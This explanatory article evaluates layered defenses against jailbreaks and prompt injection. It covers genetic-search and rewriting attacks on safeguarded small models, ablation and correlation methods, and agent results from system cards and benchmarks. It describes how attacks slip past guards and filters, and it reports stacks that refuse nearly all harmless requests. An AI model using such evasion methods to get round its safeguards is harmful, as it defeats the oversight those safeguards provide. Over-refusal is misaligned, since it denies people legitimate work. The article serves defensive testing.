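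Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to forward the invoices. The input classifier misses a polite hint but catches a blunt command. The model would follow the command but not the hint. Each layer fails when attacked separately, yet neither text gets past both. Testing both layers with the same text would reveal this, but it covers only attacks that somebody has already written, and an attacker who faces the whole stack can write new ones.

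### Seven safeguards around an older model

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all three tests with jailbreaks. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and tried to make it answer 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Their main attack was a genetic search, which wraps a request in stock framing sentences, keeps the versions that bring the model closest to complying, and recombines them. They ran it three times against each layer, with new random choices each time. In a second attack, a language model used the target's replies to rewrite the request itself. An automated grader classified the answers as harmful or not.

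| Layer | Genetic search succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe on an early part of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe on a middle part of the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Added prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
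| Majority vote over altered copies of the request | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Against the genetic search, the guard model provided nearly all the protection. The vote helped a little, and the other five layers had no clear effect. These results depend heavily on the attack. For example, the filter for improbable text blocked all 100 requests that carried an optimized string of tokens, but none of the 100 that the genetic search had written in fluent sentences.

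The rewriting attack tried a median of 24 versions per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search, and did worse against every layer except the guard. Against the guard, it succeeded on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the genetic search, because it rewrote requests into forms the guard classified as harmless. With no defense at all, it succeeded on 22%, so the guard seems to have added little protection against it, though the comparison is rough because each search ran separately. Still, a tester who had used only the genetic search would have greatly overestimated the guard.

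### Why the test needs an undefended control

In the separate attacks, the failure correlation between any two layers other than the guard was between 0.49 and 0.65. Correlations this large can arise without a weakness shared by the layers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search repeatedly on the undefended model, the successes of any two runs correlated at 0.62 on average.

No pair of layers had a correlation distinguishable from 0.62. The highest exceeded it by 0.03, while the three estimates behind the 0.62 ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Most of the correlation arose because some requests succeeded more easily than others. After accounting for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17. The layers did not fail independently, but the experiment doesn't show whether any two of them shared a weakness.

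The test with identical text needs the same control. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every layer the same 800 attack prompts. The misses of two layers, the early probe and the filter for improbable text, correlated perfectly because neither layer blocked any prompts and both passed along the model's own answers.

A high block rate can mislead in the opposite direction. The researchers repeated the study on Llama 2 7B, which refuses harmful requests more readily. The middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts on that model, but nearly all 514 would have failed anyway. The filter for unusual tokens blocked only 295, including many that would have succeeded. You can see this difference only by running the same prompts with no defense.

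### What happened to the assembled stack

A developer who has tested only the separate layers might predict that the stack fails on a request when every layer failed on it. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with genetic searches against assembled stacks:

| Stack | Predicted from separate layers | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
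| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and added prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token filter and majority vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Without the guard, the six layers together did somewhat better than the best single layer, but they achieved less than half the predicted improvement. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. With the guard, the rates are all too low for the test to distinguish between them.

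Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between layers. Luck in the search could also produce much of them. Take two runs against the undefended model and treat them as two layers that do nothing. Each run succeeds on 74% of requests, and with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on about

0.74 × 0.74 + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

The prediction for this imaginary stack is therefore 67%, below the true rate of 74%. The prediction counts a request as safe if either search happened to miss it. The gap was the same size for the two text filters, which blocked almost nothing that the genetic search wrote. Whatever the cause, the prediction overstated the stack's robustness.

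It also put the full stack's false-alarm rate at 60%, instead of the 83% reported earlier. The 23-point difference comes from harmless requests that no layer refused by itself. The added prompt and the majority vote together probably caused those refusals. The stack also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless requests.

The guard alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of harmless requests. Six more layers added no measurable security against the genetic search and more than tripled the refusals.

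### How far these results carry

The study covers single-message jailbreaks of two small models from 2023, so its percentages are weak evidence about a current email assistant. Against Llama 2, the second model, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without defenses, and the correlation between repeated runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too unstable to serve as a baseline for comparison. This kind of correlation analysis works only when attacks sometimes succeed, so it works worst on the well-defended stacks that developers most want to measure.

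The six-layer comparison did hold up on Llama 2. The stack failed on 6.3% of requests, while the predicted rate was 1.3% and the best single layer failed on 5.3%.

In the earlier version of the preprint, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) reported positive correlations for all 15 pairs they could measure, and argued that the layers fail together because they all wrap the same model. But they had no repeated runs on the undefended model for comparison, and they used shared random choices, which could make two idle layers replay the same search and appear to fail together. The current version fixes both problems and no longer supports that explanation.

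A third run also changed the result for Llama 2, where no pair had appeared to exceed the control after two runs. Anyone who repeats this work on prompt injection should plan for at least three runs, and preferably more.

### Choosing the harm and the attacker

A test of an email assistant should begin with one harm that code can check, such as an invoice reaching an outside address. Grading with a language model adds errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting these as failed attacks would have lowered the genetic search's success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for most layers.

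The measured attack success rate can vary severalfold depending on which harm is tested. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks with up to 64 attempts each. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks when they only had to change the agent's answer and on 8% when they had to change something in an application. A developer who tested only unauthorized actions would miss most of the risk of false summaries.

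A defense's design can also make it stronger against one harm than against others. One defense, ICD, gives the agent examples of refusing to enter passwords. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adapted attacks against ICD succeeded 70% of the time, but only 47% of the time on login pages. A test consisting mostly of password theft would make ICD look much better than it is overall.

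The tester then has to state what the attacker knows and can see. For the email assistant, a reasonable assumption might be that the attacker knows the general design, has a personal account to practice on and sees whatever an ordinary user sees. Small additions to these capabilities can matter. Kurakin and colleagues found that their attacks worked better when the attacker could read the target's reasoning, and when it could update its database of strategies between cases.

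### Attacking the assembled system

The attacker should work on the complete product, with every layer enabled, and revise the attack after each failure. Replaying old attacks can rank systems in the wrong order. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original injections succeeded on 0.5% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.1% against Sonnet 5. After adaptation, those rates rose to 65% and 31%. The web-agent benchmark contains a similar reversal between two defenses, SnapGuard and DeAction. Fixed attacks compromised one of its agents 16% of the time with SnapGuard and 70% with DeAction. With adapted attacks, the rates were 81% and 74%.

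An attack described as adaptive can still be weak. The handwritten adaptive attack that Narisetty and colleagues aimed at Progent did slightly worse than the ordinary one. When Kurakin and colleagues tried a published attack program on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, it broke 2, and giving it more turns did not seem to help. A version of their own attacker broke 6 with at most 25 queries to the target. They also found attackers hard to compare because few researchers publish runnable code. A tester should therefore try several attacks, report the most successful, and show that it can beat a defense that others have already beaten.

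It also helps to run every successful attack on every version of the stack, because this catches some cases where a version is weaker than its own test suggested. On Llama 2, for example, the genetic search succeeded on 15% of requests when aimed at the undefended model. Prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed had developed against the majority vote worked on the same undefended model 42% of the time.

### Removing layers one at a time

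After measuring the attack success rate against the whole stack, the tester can switch off one layer and attack again. The increase in the success rate measures what that layer contributes alongside the others, which its miss rate alone doesn't measure. Removing the guard from the seven-layer stack raised the success rate from 2% to 57%.

*AgentVisor* (2026) reports how well a prompt injection defense worked with each of its three checks removed. Direct injections succeeded 39% of the time without the suitability check. Indirect injections succeeded 13% of the time without the taint check and 9% without the integrity check, which looks for altered details in an action. The paper also reports results without a repair step, which removes the injected task and lets the agent continue but doesn't itself stop attacks. Under direct attack, the agent completed 86% of its tasks with the repair step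 and none with blocking alone.

Removal tests are informative only if the tester rewrites the attacks each time. An attack tuned to the full stack may include text that only served to fool the removed layer. In the STACK experiments, such extra text made the model's answers less useful, so an attacker with fewer layers to beat would leave it out. Reusing the old attack would then understate the damage from losing the layer. A fixed collection of attacks can also overstate the damage. If the collection consists of optimized strings, removing the filter for improbable text looks disastrous, even though an attacker facing that filter would write fluent sentences instead.

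When two layers catch the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing because the other still works, and a developer might conclude that both are useless. So the tester should also remove layers together when they seem likely to share a weakness, and test the strongest layers alone. Even without joint removals, a five-layer stack gives 12 versions to attack: the undefended model, the full stack, five single layers and five stacks with one layer missing. A developer who can't test them all should keep the undefended model, the full stack and the removals whose results would affect what to build.

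### Reporting attempts, costs and lost work

A single success rate doesn't show how many times the attacker tried. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation of Claude Opus 4.6 for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

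If the attempts had been independent, the formula for repeated attempts would have given 78.6% by the eighth. The real curve is much flatter, presumably because some cases are far harder than others. Neither number can therefore substitute for the other, and a report should include the whole curve, with the money or computing time spent to reach each point.

The report should also include how much the defenses reduce the agent's usefulness. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, tested guards on AgentDojo with two fixed attacks. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but the agent's completed harmless tasks fell from 23 of 32 to 13. Another guard allowed 2 successful attacks, and the agent still completed 22 harmless tasks. A pattern-matching guard would rank first on attack success alone because it stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent then completed only 18 of the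 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 with no guard.

Finally, the tester has to log the exact version of every model and safeguard and decide in advance what counts as a miss. Both mattered in Yang's study. Safeguards can change as well as models. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A result labelled only "Opus 4.5 with safeguards" could therefore refer to either 7.6% or 1.4%.

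### What zero successes can show

Sometimes no attack works. As in the formula for repeated attempts, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^n if each succeeds with probability p. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is the usual 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero successes in 300 independent attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 0.99%. At that rate, an attacker who emails 10,000 people would have about 100 victims. Supporting a claim that the success rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

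Alotaibi and Ahmed made 300 attempts to get past all seven layers on Llama 2, and none succeeded. But they tried 100 requests three times each, and repeated tries of the same request are not independent. Counting only the 100 requests, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3%. They report the result as finding no successful attack within their search budget, "not as a measured zero". The same stack also refused all 500 harmless requests they gave it, so little usable function remained for an attack to exploit.

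The bound applies only to the attacker in the test, and more attempts by that attacker don't extend it to others. In the preprint's earlier version, a direct attack on the six layers without the guard found no prompt that could pass them all. In the current version, the genetic search beat the corresponding stack on 57% of requests. The researchers had also changed other parts of the set-up, including how they set the thresholds, so the change of attack may not explain the whole difference.

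### Agents with safeguards on and off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares agents with and without added safeguards. The safeguards for the coding and computer-use agents were probes that look for injections in tool outputs. The browser agent used auto mode, which combines those probes with a classifier that can block the agent's actions. The table gives results with extended reasoning on.

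| Agent and model | Attempts that succeed, safeguards off | Safeguards on | Scenarios breached, safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
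| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests and 10 in the browser test. The safeguards cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 400 in the browser test but only 1.4 in the computer-use test. In two rows, attackers breached slightly more scenarios with the safeguards on. A probe is unlikely to help an attacker, so these increases are probably due to chance, and small differences in the other rows could be too.

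The browser results are strong evidence that the added layers stop attacks that the model would follow, but weaker evidence about how the layers combine. Anthropic writes that the probes act on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions "so that the two layers fail independently". This separation makes it harder for one text to fool both layers, but it doesn't guarantee independence. An injection that reads like a routine billing notice may get past the probes and also lead to a payment that the classifier labels routine.

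To test independence, Anthropic would need to publish results with only the probes and with only the classifier. If the two fail independently on attacks that the model follows, then:

rate with both = rate with probes alone × rate with classifier alone / rate with neither

Suppose injections succeed 30% of the time with neither of two layers in place and 3% of the time with either one alone. If the layers fail independently, 0.3% should succeed with both. A measured rate of 1.5% would mean that the layers often miss the same attacks. This comparison has to use the same attacks in every configuration, so it complements an adaptive attack on the full stack but can't replace one.

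For the coding test, the attackers optimized their attacks on earlier models and then reused them on the new ones, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do after practicing on Opus 5 with the probes running. Anthropic says the browser test used professional attackers and high-quality attacks, but doesn't say whether the attackers could practice against auto mode. The tables also lack false-alarm and task-completion rates for the same runs. However, Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and that they risk detection with every attempt, so its tests are in some ways harder on the agent than real attacks.

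The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on a browser test with no breaches in 129 scenarios. By the formula above, that result is still consistent with a breach rate of about 2.3%. The formula also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers might try, but Anthropic selected them. Results for the previous model, Opus 4.8, also suggest caution. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 figures for that model with safeguards showed no successful attacks in the 129 browser environments when extended reasoning was off. The July figures for auto mode, also without extended reasoning, include one breached scenario, though the safeguards or attacks may have changed between the two tests.

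### Reading a combined figure

Published claims about whole stacks often rest on one number, and a few checks can show how far to trust it. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) report that four defenses together cut successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their system has six agents that analyze financial documents and pass messages to each other. The defenses sign the messages, screen text as it enters or leaves an agent, limit each agent's tools to its role, and watch for unusual communication patterns.

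The most important thing to check is how Paul and Nandy made the attacks. They wrote 50 injections for each of 14 kinds of attack and revised the ones that failed until more of them got past the instructions in the agents' prompts. Those instructions are the 31.2% baseline. They don't describe revising the attacks against the four defenses. They therefore tested the full stack with attacks adapted to the weaker baseline, which probably exaggerates the improvement. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better.

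The arithmetic is also worth repeating. The paper gives separate results for four categories, with three or four kinds of attack in each:

| Category | Kinds of attack | Prompts only | All four defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection by the user | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Injection through tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Injection through messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinating agent | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

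Weighting each category by its number of attacks gives the reported 31.2% for the prompts alone, but it gives 3.2% for the four defenses instead of the reported 4.2%. The individual figures of 4.6% and 1.2% are also odd, because four kinds of attack with 50 injections each make 200 injections, and a plain count of successes would give a multiple of 0.5%. The error in the total makes the defenses look worse, but it is still a reason not to rely on the exact number.

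Paul and Nandy also tested each defense by itself, which makes it possible to estimate how often attacks would get past the whole stack if the defenses failed independently. For injections through tool outputs, the estimate is 6.6%, and the reported rate is lower, at 4.6%. For manipulation of the coordinating agent, the estimate is 1.3%, and the reported rate is higher, at 3.4%. None of these attacks had been adapted to the defenses.

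Signing messages cut injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%, but the totals don't explain why. A signature stops an outsider from forging a message, but one attack in this category comes from an agent that an injection has already taken over. That agent could presumably sign its own poisoned message. The test may have inserted the messages without valid signatures, in which case it did not measure the harder attack, where the compromised agent signs the message itself.

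The screening classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of messages, and the defenses added about 5% to the running time. Paul and Nandy don't report what share of ordinary tasks the agents still completed. The models date from 2024, and the baseline for each kind of attack uses the most vulnerable of three models. Their figure is good evidence that the four defenses stop most of these 700 injections. To estimate how well the stack would resist somebody trying to beat it, they would have to revise the failed injections and retry them against the defended system, as they did against the prompts.
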